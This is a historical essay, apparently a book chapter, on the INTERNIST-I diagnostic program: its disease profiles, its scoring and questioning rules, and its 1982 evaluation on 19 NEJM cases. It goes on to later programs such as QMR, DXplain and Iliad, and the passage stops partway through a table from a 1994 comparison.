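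Pople's first version traced each finding back through its possible causes in the body, looking for a single disease that could explain all the findings. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, recalls that the program's running time grew exponentially with the number of findings. If the patient had two unrelated diseases, or one stray finding that no disease explained, the search never reached an answer.

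Randolph Miller, a second-year medical student who could program, joined in March 1973, just as Myers and Pople were giving up on this version. At Myers's suggestion, the new version linked findings directly to diseases and left out most of the mechanisms in between. Pople, Myers and Miller (1975) described it in *DIALOG*. The fact that Lockheed already had a system called DIALOG forced them to drop that name, which was the program's first.

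### The knowledge base

By 1982 the knowledge base covered more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, estimated that the work had taken 15 person-years. Each disease had a profile, a list of the findings that occur in it. To write a profile, a volunteer, often a medical student, typically spent two to four weeks reading 50 to 250 journal articles. A finding was included only if two separate groups had reported it in patients they had seen themselves. The average profile had 85 findings, and Myers led a seminar to review each profile.

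When the program got a case wrong, Myers looked for a gap in the profiles, but he filled it only if the published literature supported the change. Miller describes this as a decision not to tune the knowledge base to particular test cases.

The program used three numbers. The evoking strength measured how strongly a finding suggested a particular disease, and the frequency measured how often patients with that disease had the finding. The import measured how much a finding needed to be explained, whatever disease the patient had.

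| Value | Evoking strength | Frequency | Import |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Too common to suggest any disease | Not used | Not used |
| 1 | The disease is a rare cause of the finding | Rare in the disease | Usually unimportant, common in healthy people |
| 2 | The disease causes a substantial minority of instances | A substantial minority of patients have it | Often safe to ignore, depending on context |
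| 3 | The disease is the most common cause, but not by far | About half of patients have it | Medium importance |
| 4 | The disease is by far the most common cause | Most patients have it | Rarely safe to ignore |
| 5 | The finding proves the disease | Essentially all patients have it | A final diagnosis must explain it |

A finding can score high on one scale and low on another. Most patients with alcoholic hepatitis, a liver inflammation caused by drinking, have a fever, so fever has a frequency of 4. But it has so many causes that its evoking strength for the disease is 0. Myers gives a massively enlarged spleen as an example of import 5 and loss of appetite as an example of import 1.

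Frequency is a rough version of the likelihood in Bayes' rule, and the volunteers could estimate it from published cases. Evoking strength came mainly from the judgment of Myers and other senior clinicians. Evoking strength also depends on how common the disease is, because a common disease causes more instances of a finding than a rare one. INTERNIST-I therefore had no separate priors, and a hospital with an unusual mix of patients could not simply enter its own, as Ledley and Lusted had wanted practitioners to do. Clinicians' estimates had made the Leeds program less accurate, though a six-step scale requires less precision than a percentage.

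The knowledge base also had about 2,600 links between diseases, such as one disease causing another or making it more likely. Another 6,500 entries described how findings depend on each other. For instance, a patient with infrequent menstrual periods must be female, so the program did not have to prompt for the patient's sex.

### Scoring a disease

The user entered the findings the patient had and those the patient was known not to have. The program looked up every disease whose profile included any of the findings present. Each disease gained points for the findings it explained, and lost points for expected findings that were absent and for present findings it did not explain. Findings that nobody had checked did not affect the score.

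| Value | Finding explained, by evoking strength | Expected finding absent, by frequency | Finding unexplained, by import |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | | |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

The points rise steeply because, according to Pople, Myers's team meant two findings of strength 4 to count as much as one of strength 5, and two of strength 3 as much as one of strength 4.

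The printed profile of alcoholic hepatitis shows how the sum works. An invented patient has jaundice, a fever and spider angiomata (small red blood vessels that spread out under the skin like a spider's legs), and has been drinking recently. A liver biopsy shows Mallory bodies, which are clumps of abnormal protein inside the liver cells. The patient's appetite is normal. The patient also has one finding, with an import of 3, that is not in the profile.

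| Item | Value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Jaundice | Evoking strength 1 | +4 |
| Fever | Evoking strength 0 | +1 |
| Recent alcohol | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Spider angiomata | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Mallory bodies | Evoking strength 3 | +20 |
| Loss of appetite, absent | Frequency 4 | −15 |
| Unexplained finding | Import 3 | −10 |
| Total | | 20 |

Without the biopsy the total would be 0. Alcoholic hepatitis could still come first, because only the comparison with other diseases matters.

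Adding points this way counts overlapping evidence twice, much as Warner's program would have done with clubbing and cyanosis. For example, patients with a high level of conjugated bilirubin (the form the liver has processed) in the blood usually have bilirubin in the urine too. Each finding has an evoking strength of 2 for alcoholic hepatitis, so the two together add 20 points to the disease's score, even though they are nearly the same fact. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that this made the program too heavily favor the most common explanation for a group of findings.

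Once the program had concluded that a patient had a disease, it gave each linked disease a bonus of 20 points times the frequency on the link. For example, alcoholic hepatitis leads to hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver failure, with a frequency of 2. If the program concluded that a patient had alcoholic hepatitis, it would therefore add 40 points to the score for hepatic encephalopathy, as much as it would for a finding with an evoking strength of 4.

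### Which diseases compete

When diseases are ranked by score, the top two might be rival explanations for the same jaundice, or the patient might have both. The program separated these situations with one rule: two diseases compete if together they explain no more of the patient's findings than one of them does alone.

INTERNIST-I treated two diseases as competitors if together they explained no more of the patient's findings than one of them did alone. For example, if a patient has jaundice, pale stools, a fever and a weak arm, hepatitis explains everything except the arm. A simple blockage of the bile duct explains only the jaundice and the stools, so it competes with hepatitis. A stroke explains only the weak arm, but hepatitis doesn't explain that, so the patient may have both. The program took the disease with the highest score, grouped it with its competitors and worked on that group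 alone.

The team originally planned to group diseases into fixed categories, such as infections of the liver. But infectious mononucleosis affects both the liver and the lymph nodes, and each disease could belong to only one category. The team avoided this problem by grouping diseases by the findings they explained in a particular patient. Diseases that affect the whole body still had an unfair advantage because their long profiles explained so many findings, so the team split some of them up. Lupus of the kidney then competed with other kidney diseases, and lupus of the brain with other brain diseases.

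If the leading disease had no competitors, the program diagnosed it at once. Otherwise, the program diagnosed it only if it was at least 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor. Miller and colleagues chose 90 because it is slightly more than the 80 points given for a finding that proves a disease. This rule let the program reach a diagnosis by elimination, without a biopsy or other definitive test, but the diagnosis could be wrong if the group of competing diseases didn't include the right one.

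A 1981 MIT thesis by H. Sherman, which Pople summarizes, compared this rule with a fixed threshold. Sherman ran two programs with the same knowledge base on 35 cases of birth defects. One used INTERNIST-I's method, and the other used that of the Present Illness Program, from MIT and Tufts, which accepted any disease whose score passed the threshold. INTERNIST-I's method found the correct diagnosis in 34 cases and reached no conclusion in the other. The threshold method found it in 30, reached no conclusion in 4 and gave a wrong diagnosis in 2, including one case where it also gave the correct one. The differences in errors and missing answers weren't statistically significant. But in both cases with a wrong diagnosis, another disease had almost the same score, so a program that required a clear lead would have kept asking questions.

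### Choosing the next question

When the leader was not far enough ahead, the program asked for more findings. It chose its questions in one of three ways, depending on how close the competitors were:

- **Pursuing**, when the nearest competitor was 46 to 89 points behind. The program asked about findings with a high evoking strength for the leader, which might settle the matter.
- **Ruling out**, when five or more diseases were within 45 points of the leader. It asked about findings that nearly always occur in those diseases, since a "no" would push some of them down the list.
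- **Discriminating**, when two to four diseases were within 45 points. It looked for the answers that would separate their scores the most.

The program's questions covered the patient's history first, then the physical examination, and then laboratory tests, with the expensive or dangerous ones last. After each small batch of answers, it recalculated every score and formed a new group, so it could switch to a different problem midway.

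Pople's *Internist-I transcript* (1982) shows such a switch. The patient was a heavy drinker with fever, jaundice, failing kidneys and recent exposure to small wild animals. The program first tried to rule out some of five diseases that affect the liver. Four "no" answers about abdominal pain lowered their scores, and leptospirosis, an infection that people catch from animals, moved to the top. The patient had also had shaking chills, which put leptospirosis well ahead of the other diseases, and a positive antibody test then confirmed it.

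INTERNIST-I then concluded that the infection had reached the liver and turned to the kidneys. It asked at least 20 more questions about them without reaching a conclusion. Pople thought most experienced physicians would have considered leptospirosis in several organs from the start. The program could work on only one group of competing diseases at a time, so it arrived at the same idea piece by piece.

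If the program ran out of useful questions while several diseases still had similar scores, it printed them in ranked order without choosing one. It stopped altogether when no unexplained finding had an import above 2. A full session took the user 60 to 90 minutes.

### Case 30-1969

The program's makers published a complete example, a case from the NEJM conferences that they ran on May 15, 1981. The patient was a woman over 55 with jaundice, an abdomen swollen with fluid, an enlarged liver and a flapping tremor of the hands. She also had arthritis and sharp chest pain when she breathed. The user entered 50 findings that she had and 15 that she did not have. The absent findings included chronic alcoholism and fever. Every entry had to match the program's vocabulary. The user entered the findings as a single list because the program could not represent the order in which they had appeared.

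The program put chronic active hepatitis, a long-lasting inflammation of the liver, at the top. It explained 24 of the findings, and its one close competitor was primary biliary cirrhosis, in which the small bile ducts inside the liver are gradually destroyed. With two diseases this close, the program began discriminating:

1. It asked whether the patient's cholesterol was low, which would favor hepatitis. The printed case didn't mention cholesterol, so the user answered "not available".
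2. It asked about fatty deposits in the skin and about target cells, red blood cells that look like a bull's-eye. The patient had neither, and this favored hepatitis.
3. It asked two questions about urea in the blood, a measure of kidney function. The program had no interest in the kidneys themselves. It was about to ask for a urine test that kidney failure makes unreliable, and the knowledge base required it to check first.
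4. The result of the urine test was not available either, but hepatitis was now far enough ahead, and the program concluded it.

The program then removed the findings that hepatitis explained and started again with the rest. The weight gain, the swollen abdomen and the low protein in the abdominal fluid pointed to transudative ascites, fluid that leaks out of blood vessels because of pressure rather than inflammation. The program gave this diagnosis a bonus because hepatitis can cause it, and concluded it without asking any questions.

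In the next round, hepatic encephalopathy came first. It explained the tremor, the fast pulse and the high level of ammonia in the blood, and it too had a bonus from hepatitis. The program was now pursuing a single diagnosis, and its next question was about a chemical in the fluid around the brain and spine. It first checked whether anyone had taken a sample. Nobody had, and there were no other useful tests to ask about. In that situation the program did not require the usual 90-point lead, so it concluded hepatic encephalopathy without it.

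The user stopped the session because the program had covered all the relevant major diagnoses. It would otherwise have gone on to the arthritis and the chest pain. The patient had tested positive for rheumatoid factor and on a blood test associated with lupus, but the program had already attributed both results to hepatitis, so neither could have raised the score for rheumatoid arthritis or lupus in a later round.

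### Why a conclusion was final

Removing explained findings kept the program from diagnosing the same jaundice repeatedly and allowed it to make several diagnoses in one patient. Myers remembered a case in which it got eleven right. But removing findings also made a mistake very hard to correct. Suppose a later biopsy had shown that the woman in Case 30-1969 had primary biliary cirrhosis. The program had already removed most of the evidence for that disease from the scoring when it concluded hepatitis, and it would have automatically attributed any new finding that fit both diseases to hepatitis. The bonuses for ascites and encephalopathy also depended on hepatitis. To revise the diagnosis, the program would have had to restore the findings, cancel the bonuses and repeat every later round, and it had no procedure for doing so.

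A correct diagnosis could also lead to further errors, because INTERNIST-I credited a disease with explaining any of the patient's findings that appeared in its profile, whether or not the disease could have caused them in that patient. Pople's example is portal hypertension, high pressure in the vein that carries blood to the liver. It can make a patient vomit blood, but only if it produces varices, swollen veins in the esophagus, and they burst. The profile listed both varices and vomiting blood without connecting them. INTERNIST-I could therefore attribute bleeding to portal hypertension in a patient who had no varices, and never look for the ulcer that caused it.

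Pople designed a successor, CADUCEUS, to fix these faults. Its knowledge base would bring back the chains of causes from the abandoned first program, so that CADUCEUS could check whether varices were present before naming them as a cause. It would also link each finding directly to broad categories such as liver disease, so that the program could find a common explanation without searching every chain. A disease could belong to several categories.

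CADUCEUS would also keep several complete explanations of a case at once. In one, a single liver disease might account for a patient's anemia, jaundice and bleeding, while in another the bleeding might be a separate problem. If an examination of the esophagus then showed no varices, the program would drop every explanation that relied on them and return to one that didn't. Pople estimated that ten partial descriptions of a patient can combine in about ten million ways, too many for the program to try, so it would have to start with the simplest explanations and treat each as provisional.

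The medical knowledge was harder to supply than the algorithms. CADUCEUS needed data on how severe each finding was and when it appeared in the course of a disease, but few published case series recorded this, and those that did had no standard way of doing so. According to Miller, Myers said he had already spent a person-decade on INTERNIST-I's profiles and did not have another "person-century" left for Pople's. Myers and Miller kept the existing knowledge base and built a program for personal computers, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), around it.

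## The 1982 test of INTERNIST-I on 19 published cases

While building INTERNIST-I, the Pittsburgh team ran hundreds of cases through it, many of them from NEJM conferences, and used its failures to find gaps in the disease profiles, so those cases could not provide a fair test. For the program's first systematic evaluation, published in NEJM in August 1982, Miller and colleagues used conferences from 1969, a year from which nobody had yet entered an NEJM case, and left the knowledge base unchanged until the test was over. Researchers who test LLMs on published cases face a similar problem because the models may have memorized those cases.

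The test cases may not have been completely separate from the material used to build the program. Miller explains that for very rare diseases the profile writers had only individual case reports, and a 1969 conference could have been among them. But a case that contributed a few findings to one profile would have helped the program much less than a case the team had used to look for its mistakes.

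### Choosing and scoring the cases

Project members read the final diagnoses of Cases 1 to 42 of 1969 and rejected every case with a major diagnosis that was missing from the knowledge base. That left 19 of the 42 cases. Miller and colleagues did not find this surprising, because they estimated that the knowledge base covered 70% to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If a case has three major diagnoses, the chance that all three are covered is at best 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%, which is close to the 45% of cases that were kept.

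They add that the excluded diagnoses were no rarer or more complex than the included ones. However, the excluded patients probably had more diseases each. By the same arithmetic, a patient with one major diagnosis has a 75% chance of being included, and a patient with four has a 32% chance. The 19 included cases averaged 2.3 major diagnoses.

Someone then translated each case into the program's vocabulary, using only what the discussant could read before the pathologist spoke. The paper mentions no precaution against hindsight, although project members had read the final diagnoses before anyone entered a case. A translator who knows that the patient had pancreatitis may unintentionally choose terms that suit that diagnosis.

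A major diagnosis was one central to the patient's problem. A disease counted as minor if it was clinically less relevant, if the printed case described it only in part, or if treatment had already resolved it. The 19 cases contained 43 major diagnoses, and the team scored each one separately for the program, the patient's hospital clinicians, and the discussant. The team took most of the correct diagnoses from the pathologist's findings, but also accepted a clinical syndrome if everyone agreed that the patient had it.

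A correct diagnosis could earn credit as either definitive or tentative. A definitive diagnosis stated outright that the patient had the disease, which for INTERNIST-I meant that the program had concluded it. A tentative diagnosis was an unresolved list with the correct disease at the top. A list with the correct disease in second place counted as wrong, a strict rule close to top-1 accuracy applied to each disease instead of each case. The rule was easier to apply to the program, which printed its lists in order, than to a discussant, whose leading diagnosis the graders had to find in several pages of prose.

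### What the three groups got right and wrong

| | INTERNIST-I | Hospital clinicians | Discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, definitive | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| **Correct, total (of 43)** | **25 (58%)** | **28 (65%)** | **35 (81%)** |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong, definitive | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Wrong, tentative | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| **Wrong, total** | **11** | **13** | **13** |

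The discussants' 81% is not directly comparable with the 42% that Niebyl found for 1962, because she counted whole cases, while diagnoses were scored separately in the 1982 test. A discussant who found two of a patient's three diseases would have been only "partly correct" in her table but earns two-thirds of the credit here.

The discussants found the most diseases and also made the most wrong definitive diagnoses, because they committed themselves most often. They gave 40 definitive diagnoses, compared with 31 from the clinicians and 22 from the program. The share that turned out wrong was similar, at 28% for the discussants, 26% for the clinicians and 23% for the program. Discussants at a case conference are expected to give an answer, while INTERNIST-I normally reached a conclusion only when one diagnosis had a 90-point lead.

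So the program made few wrong definitive diagnoses partly because of that threshold. If Miller and colleagues had treated all its tentative first choices as definitive, it would have had 25 right and 11 wrong. The discussants had 29 right and 11 wrong, not counting their tentative answers.

Miller and colleagues also added the missed and wrong diagnoses together, for totals of 29 errors by the program, 28 by the clinicians and 21 by the discussants. These totals are hard to interpret because they can count one mistake twice. Diagnosing liver cancer in a patient who has pancreatitis counts as two errors, a missed diagnosis and a wrong one, while giving no diagnosis counts as one. Which outcome is worse for the patient depends on what the doctors would do next.

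### Was the program as good as the hospital's doctors?

In their abstract, Miller and colleagues call the program's performance "qualitatively similar" to that of the hospital clinicians but inferior to that of the discussants. The program got 25 of 43 diagnoses right, three fewer than the clinicians, and the sample is too small to show whether that difference is real. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true success rates that fit the result, runs from 43% to 72% for the program and from 50% to 78% for the clinicians. The program could therefore be much worse than the clinicians or somewhat better.

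Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the 43 diagnoses as independent. Each of INTERNIST-I's conclusions affected the later ones, so one early mistake could cause more in the same case. In the extreme, if the diagnoses in each case were either all right or all wrong, there would be only 19 independent observations, and the program's interval would run from about 36% to 77%.

Chance is a less convincing explanation for the ten-diagnosis gap between the program and the discussants. The paper doesn't list exactly which diagnoses each of them missed, but its totals limit how much the misses can overlap. If the diagnoses were independent, the probability of a gap this large by chance would be between 0.2% and 6%, depending on the overlap.

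Comparing INTERNIST-I with the discussants is fairer than comparing it with the clinicians, because the program and the discussants worked from the same printed text. The clinicians had the patient in front of them, which can both help and hinder diagnosis. The UPI story *Computer programmed to diagnose disease*, which ran in the North Shore News (1982), describes the hospital doctors as "forced to make immediate decisions", while the consultants who reviewed the cases later had time and access to more knowledge, as the computer did. The phrase "similar to the clinicians" therefore describes results from different tasks. On the task the program shared with the discussants, it did clearly worse than they did.

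The program had one advantage over both groups of doctors, because its knowledge came from the literature up to about 1981 and they had made their diagnoses in 1969. Miller estimates that the known findings of a typical disease change by 1% to 3% a year, so between a tenth and a third of a disease's profile might have been new after twelve years. The advantage was probably modest, since in many cases the new findings would be results of laboratory tests that nobody had run in 1969.

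A program that scores below an expert can still help if it finds what the expert misses. The paper reports that INTERNIST-I missed 18 diagnoses, 11 of which the clinicians, the discussant or both had also missed. It found 7 others that at least one of them had missed. From these counts, the program found 7 of the 18 diagnoses that at least one of them missed (39%) and 18 of the 25 that both got right (72%). It had trouble with much the same diseases as the doctors did. In four of the five situations where it made a wrong definitive diagnosis, the discussant had also made a wrong diagnosis.

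At most, the program could have raised the hospital clinicians' total to 35 correct diagnoses, the number the discussants reached without a computer. For that to happen, all 7 of those finds would have to be diseases the clinicians had missed, and the clinicians would have to accept every one while ignoring the program's 11 wrong suggestions. Real doctors would not have known which suggestions to ignore.

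### What the 23 dropped cases do to the score

The score of 58% applies only to patients whose major diseases were all in the knowledge base. A doctor who doesn't yet know the diagnosis can't tell whether a patient belongs to that group.

Nobody ran the 23 dropped cases, but it is possible to estimate what they would have done to the result:

1. If they had as many major diagnoses per case as the others, there were about 52 in all.
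2. Each case had at least one that the program could not name, so at most 29 were within its reach.
3. If it found 58% of those 29, it would have gained about 17 correct diagnoses.
4. Adding the 25 it actually found gives 42 out of 95, or 44%.

Multiplying 58% by the estimated coverage of 70% to 75% gives nearly the same answer, 41% to 44%. Both calculations are rather generous, since they assume that a missing disease causes no other errors. If the real disease was missing, the program might have chosen a competing diagnosis by elimination, which would have distorted the later rounds, so wrong diagnoses would probably have increased along with misses.

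Miller and colleagues defend the exclusions by saying that a case with a missing diagnosis "would not be a fair test for the system". That is reasonable for testing whether the scoring and grouping rules work, because the team could always write more profiles, but much less reasonable for comparing the program with doctors, whose knowledge also has gaps and who had no cases removed for that reason. Nobody scored the doctors on the 23 dropped cases either, so including those cases might have changed the doctors' percentages too. Miller seems to have been open about the problem. The North Shore News reports him as saying that the program covered only about 70% of what was known in internal medicine and that this made the situation artificial.

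### Errors of cause, place and time

Miller and colleagues traced INTERNIST-I's errors to either its knowledge base or its design. The most common error, attributing a finding to the wrong disease, occurred six times.

In Case 17-1969, which the paper gives as an example, the patient had hypokalemia (low blood potassium), and INTERNIST-I diagnosed hepatic encephalopathy. Low potassium can help bring on hepatic encephalopathy, so it appeared in that disease's profile. But the profile did not separate factors that contribute to a disease from its effects. Once the program had concluded encephalopathy, it marked the low potassium as explained and stopped looking for a cause. A physician would have asked why the potassium was low, and the answer might have been another diagnosis.

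In Case 23-1969, INTERNIST-I concluded that the patient had a hepatoma, a cancer of the liver, when the real disease was pancreatitis. Something was pressing on the patient's stomach, and the program could not distinguish pressure from the pancreas from pressure from the liver. A physician looking at an X-ray often can, because a swollen pancreas, which lies behind the stomach, pushes on it from a different direction than an enlarged liver, which lies mostly to the right.

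The team had in a sense chosen this weakness when it gave up Pople's first program, which contained a lot of anatomy. Diagnosticians know that the liver sits in the upper right of the abdomen, under the diaphragm, but Myers says this knowledge stays "subconscious" in most cases. Leaving it out was probably right for most patients, but it left the program unable to handle the minority of cases where the diagnosis depends on anatomical position.

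Two more failures occurred because the program did not handle severity well. In one, it did not properly account for how low a patient's potassium was. In the other, it did not account for how badly vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, had affected an organ system. The team could sometimes get around this by splitting a finding into grades. For instance, the profile of alcoholic hepatitis lists three ranges for a liver enzyme in the blood. But someone had to foresee the need and write the grades into every profile they affected.

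INTERNIST-I's handling of time was harder to fix. Miller gives the example of a patient with appendicitis, who first has pain around the navel, then several hours later pain in the lower right of the abdomen, and then a fever. Another patient has long had lower-right pain and a fever from Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, and later develops pain around the navel. A physician would hardly confuse the two, but in INTERNIST-I's vocabulary they differed only in that one had "abdomen pain acute" and the other "abdomen pain chronic". The team could create special findings that included timing, such as a blood transfusion two to six months before an attack of hepatitis B, but Myers concedes that neither INTERNIST-I nor its successor solved the problem.

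Some errors came from omissions or mistakes in the disease profiles. Myers explains that if a profile leaves out a finding, the program treats it as one the disease never causes and counts it against the diagnosis. Under the scoring rules, omitting a finding with an import of 4 lowers the correct disease's score by 20 points. If a competing disease's profile includes the finding with an evoking strength of 2, that disease gains 10 points. A single omission can therefore shift the difference between their scores by 30 points, a third of the lead the program needed to conclude a diagnosis.

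A student with library access could repair an omission in an afternoon, but correcting misattributed findings required the chains of causes that Pople planned for CADUCEUS. Miller and colleagues expected these chains to reduce double counting as well. A single intermediate state, "abnormal bilirubin metabolism and transport", would explain bilirubin in both the blood and the urine, and the program would give a disease points for that state only once.

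### The warning and the reception

Miller and colleagues meant the test to illustrate the program's strengths and weaknesses and to give a rough estimate of its ability. They wrote that conferences "should not be used" to validate a program for the clinic, and they thought INTERNIST-I's errors already showed that it was not reliable enough for clinical use. They called for a later trial, once the program had been improved, to compare it with clinicians on current patients for accuracy, cost and danger to the patient.

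Looking back in 2010, Miller calls tests like this one "in vitro" because the cases, the setting or both are artificial. He still thinks they are the right way to begin, since a bad program can't hurt anyone in them. But they don't show whether busy doctors would put up with the program or whether its advice would be worth the time, which were important questions for INTERNIST-I because it needed more than an hour per case. Only an "in vivo" study, with doctors using the program on their own patients, could answer them.

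Newspapers described the program a little more favorably than its makers did. The North Shore News reported that INTERNIST had performed "as well in test cases as patients' original doctors", but the difference between them was inconclusive, which does not show that they performed equally well. The same sentence in the newspaper did say that the program fell short of the doctors who reviewed the cases afterward. Miller hoped that such programs would reach the competence of physicians in "five to 10 years". He compared the program to a textbook that helps a doctor remember, and said he would never want a doctor to use a computer on him without being able to override it.

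Specialists were more skeptical. The same volume of NEJM carried an editorial by Octo Barnett, who had developed a medical record system at Massachusetts General Hospital, which supplied the test cases. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, credit Barnett with noticing some of the faults they describe. By then half of Miller's ten years had passed, and they found few if any programs working as consultants to physicians.

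Schwartz and his colleagues granted that programs which match a patient's findings to stored profiles often perform impressively, and they credited INTERNIST-I with handling patients who had several diseases at once, but they thought its weaknesses ruled it out as a consultant. Besides poor handling of severity and time and a lack of explanations, they named two faults that Miller and colleagues had not singled out. Such programs could not recognize how one disease, or earlier treatment, alters the signs of another disease. These are serious faults in a hospital, where many patients have more than one disease and most have already had some treatment. The criticism also covered the Present Illness Program, a rival that Schwartz had helped to build.

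In their retrospective, *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, Szolovits and Pauker judge the period more favorably, writing that the early expert systems matched human experts on "bounded but challenging" tasks. MYCIN's result on meningitis fits that description, but INTERNIST-I's does not, because internal medicine is not a bounded task and the experts did better on the 1969 cases.

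The collection of disease profiles outlasted the test. Schwartz and colleagues already thought that doctors might get more from the profiles than from a textbook, since a textbook gives only words such as "frequently" or "uncommonly" for how often a finding occurs, while each INTERNIST-I profile gave a number. They expected a program using this data to produce lists of possible diseases that were too long to narrow the diagnosis much but useful for checking that a doctor had overlooked nothing. Wolfram (1994) reached a similar view in *An Appraisal of INTERNIST-I*, which surveyed evaluations of the program. He judged the knowledge base to be the project's major result and thought its most successful use in the near future would be as an "electronic textbook" in QMR.

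## Personal-computer programs and their tests, 1983 to 1999

In the early 1980s, running INTERNIST-I required an account on a computer at Stanford University, and getting an account took federal grant money. Even Myers read his own knowledge base on paper, in printouts of several hundred pages that Randolph Miller made for him each month from the Stanford files. When IBM's personal computer came out, Miller wrote a program that displayed the disease profiles on a screen and let Myers sort them as he liked. Miller then added diagnostic functions, and by the mid-1980s the program had become Quick Medical Reference (QMR). Fred Masarie, a doctor, wrote much of it with him.

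QMR kept INTERNIST-I's profiles and the numbers in them, but gave physicians more ways to use them. At the simplest of the three levels Miller describes, QMR was an electronic textbook. A physician could find out within seconds which findings from the history and examination best predict lupus, or which diseases most resemble gout. At the most elaborate level, it ranked diseases for a full list of a patient's findings, much as INTERNIST-I had done.

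The intermediate level combined a few profiles at a time. In Miller's example, a physician enters fever, a certain heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count, and QMR returns 135 ranked possibilities, with subacute bacterial endocarditis first. The list also includes acute lymphocytic leukemia, and rheumatoid arthritis combined with two of its complications. If the patient does have endocarditis, top-1 accuracy counts this result as fully correct. But a physician who already suspected endocarditis learns little from the list, and one who didn't still has 134 other possibilities to consider.

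Other functions at this level started from a diagnosis. When the physician named a disease, QMR listed the patient's findings that the disease explained, the expected findings that were absent, and the findings nobody had checked yet, which were good ones to check next. For diabetes mellitus, it could also list findings to look for in the eyes, kidneys and heart to detect complications.

### The argument against the "Greek Oracle"

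In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) wrote that early developers, including themselves, were partly responsible for doctors' lack of interest in diagnostic programs. They used "Greek Oracle" to describe a program that takes over the case from the physician. The program chooses the questions, the physician answers them, and the program then gives its conclusion. INTERNIST-I and MYCIN both worked this way.

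Shortliffe, who built MYCIN, accepted the criticism. He wrote in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* (1991) that an oracle makes poor use of the physician's skill at observing patients and doesn't let the physician decide where in a case the program's knowledge would help most.

Miller says the team came to realize that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is hard. The doctor treating the invented woman with a fever, a new murmur and low iron may already suspect a heart valve problem and want to know only whether endocarditis would explain her low iron. The doctor could find that out from QMR in under a minute, whereas a session with INTERNIST-I would have taken an hour or more, much of it spent on things the doctor already knew.

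This argument has a weakness. Myers had turned to computers because doctors miss diseases that never occur to them, and a tool that only responds to the physician's questions helps least with those. INTERNIST-I scored every disease that matched any of the findings, whether or not the physician had thought of it. QMR could still do this in its full case analysis, but the physician had to choose that function, enter enough findings and take the resulting list seriously. The results of several later trials depended on these steps.

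### DXplain, Iliad and Meditel

DXplain came from Massachusetts General Hospital, the source of the NEJM cases, and its developers included Octo Barnett, who had written the skeptical editorial about INTERNIST-I in 1982. They began work in the mid-1980s and used a scoring method much like INTERNIST-I's, but added extra weight for nonspecific findings that came from different organ systems. Joint pain alone, for example, suggests very little, but joint pain with a rash and protein in the urine suggests a disease that affects the whole body, such as lupus. DXplain also suggested further findings that would support or rule out the leading diseases.

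Iliad came from the University of Utah, where Homer Warner again used probabilities, as he had for heart defects in 1961. For each disease, the knowledge base recorded how common it was and how often each finding occurred in patients with and without it. Iliad combined these figures using Bayes' rule. It also grouped findings that tend to occur together, a fix Warner had earlier used on a smaller scale for clubbing and cyanosis.

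A user of Iliad therefore saw an estimated probability beside each disease, while QMR's scores were meaningful only relative to one another. Iliad's probabilities may not have been accurate, since the Leeds program had done badly with clinicians' estimates. Lincoln and colleagues (1991) describe an early version with about 470 diagnoses. It had a consultation mode and two modes in which students worked up simulated patients. At its own university, Iliad was adopted mainly as a teaching tool.

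Meditel, a commercial program, also covered internal medicine and returned a ranked list.

### Early results

Researchers tested all four programs during these years in small studies that differed widely in their cases and users. *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, a 2016 meta-analysis, pooled the results into the rates below, which show the share of cases in which each program retrieved the correct diagnosis.

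| Program | Articles | Correct diagnosis retrieved | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditel | 3 | 81% | 74% to 88% |
| DXplain | 3 | 68% | 57% to 79% |
| QMR | 9 | 64% | 55% to 73% |
| Iliad | 9 | 62% | 38% to 86% |

These averages don't reliably rank the programs. In the meta-analysis, an estimated 99% of the variation between studies of Iliad, and 87% for QMR, reflects real differences rather than chance. When results differ that much, their average is a poor guide to how a program would do on the next patient. Meditel's lead is based on three articles, which may have used easier cases.

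Published conferences had also become a doubtful test for QMR in particular, because its makers kept using them to find gaps in its disease profiles. Miller counts about 2,000 practice cases over two decades, so unused conferences like those of 1969 must have become harder to find.

QMR did worse in a test on hospital patients. Two Canadian physicians, who knew QMR but were not experts in it, worked independently from the charts of 154 patients whom other doctors had referred with an undiagnosed illness. All the patients had an objectively proven final diagnosis. One physician got the correct diagnosis from QMR in 62 cases (40%), and the other in 56 (36%). Their totals differed slightly even though the program and the patients were the same. The user decides which facts in a chart to enter and which of the program's terms fits each one, so the results of any QMR test depend partly on the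 user.

### 105 unpublished cases

The largest comparison of the period, *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994), used 105 real patients whose illnesses had been hard to diagnose, rather than cases from the published conferences. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of the cases and, as a group, drew up a ranked list of the diagnoses that a good physician should consider in each. The researchers then entered every case into DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR, using the vocabulary that each developer supplied, and compared the programs' lists with the experts'.

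To keep the cases valid for later tests, the researchers never released them to the public, so developers could not study them in advance or adjust a program to fit them. The precaution was still useful thirty years later, when researchers used some of the 1994 cases to test LLMs.

Berner and colleagues scored the programs on several measures, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose the experts list eight reasonable diagnoses for a patient, and a program lists twenty, three of which are on the experts' list. The experts review the other seventeen and agree that two were also worth considering. The program has then covered three of the experts' eight diagnoses (38%), five of its twenty entries are relevant (25%), and it has made two useful additions. Separately, it gets credit for the correct diagnosis if the disease the patient actually had is anywhere among the twenty.

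| Measure | Result for the four programs |
|---|---|
| Cases with the correct diagnosis on the list | 52% to 71% |
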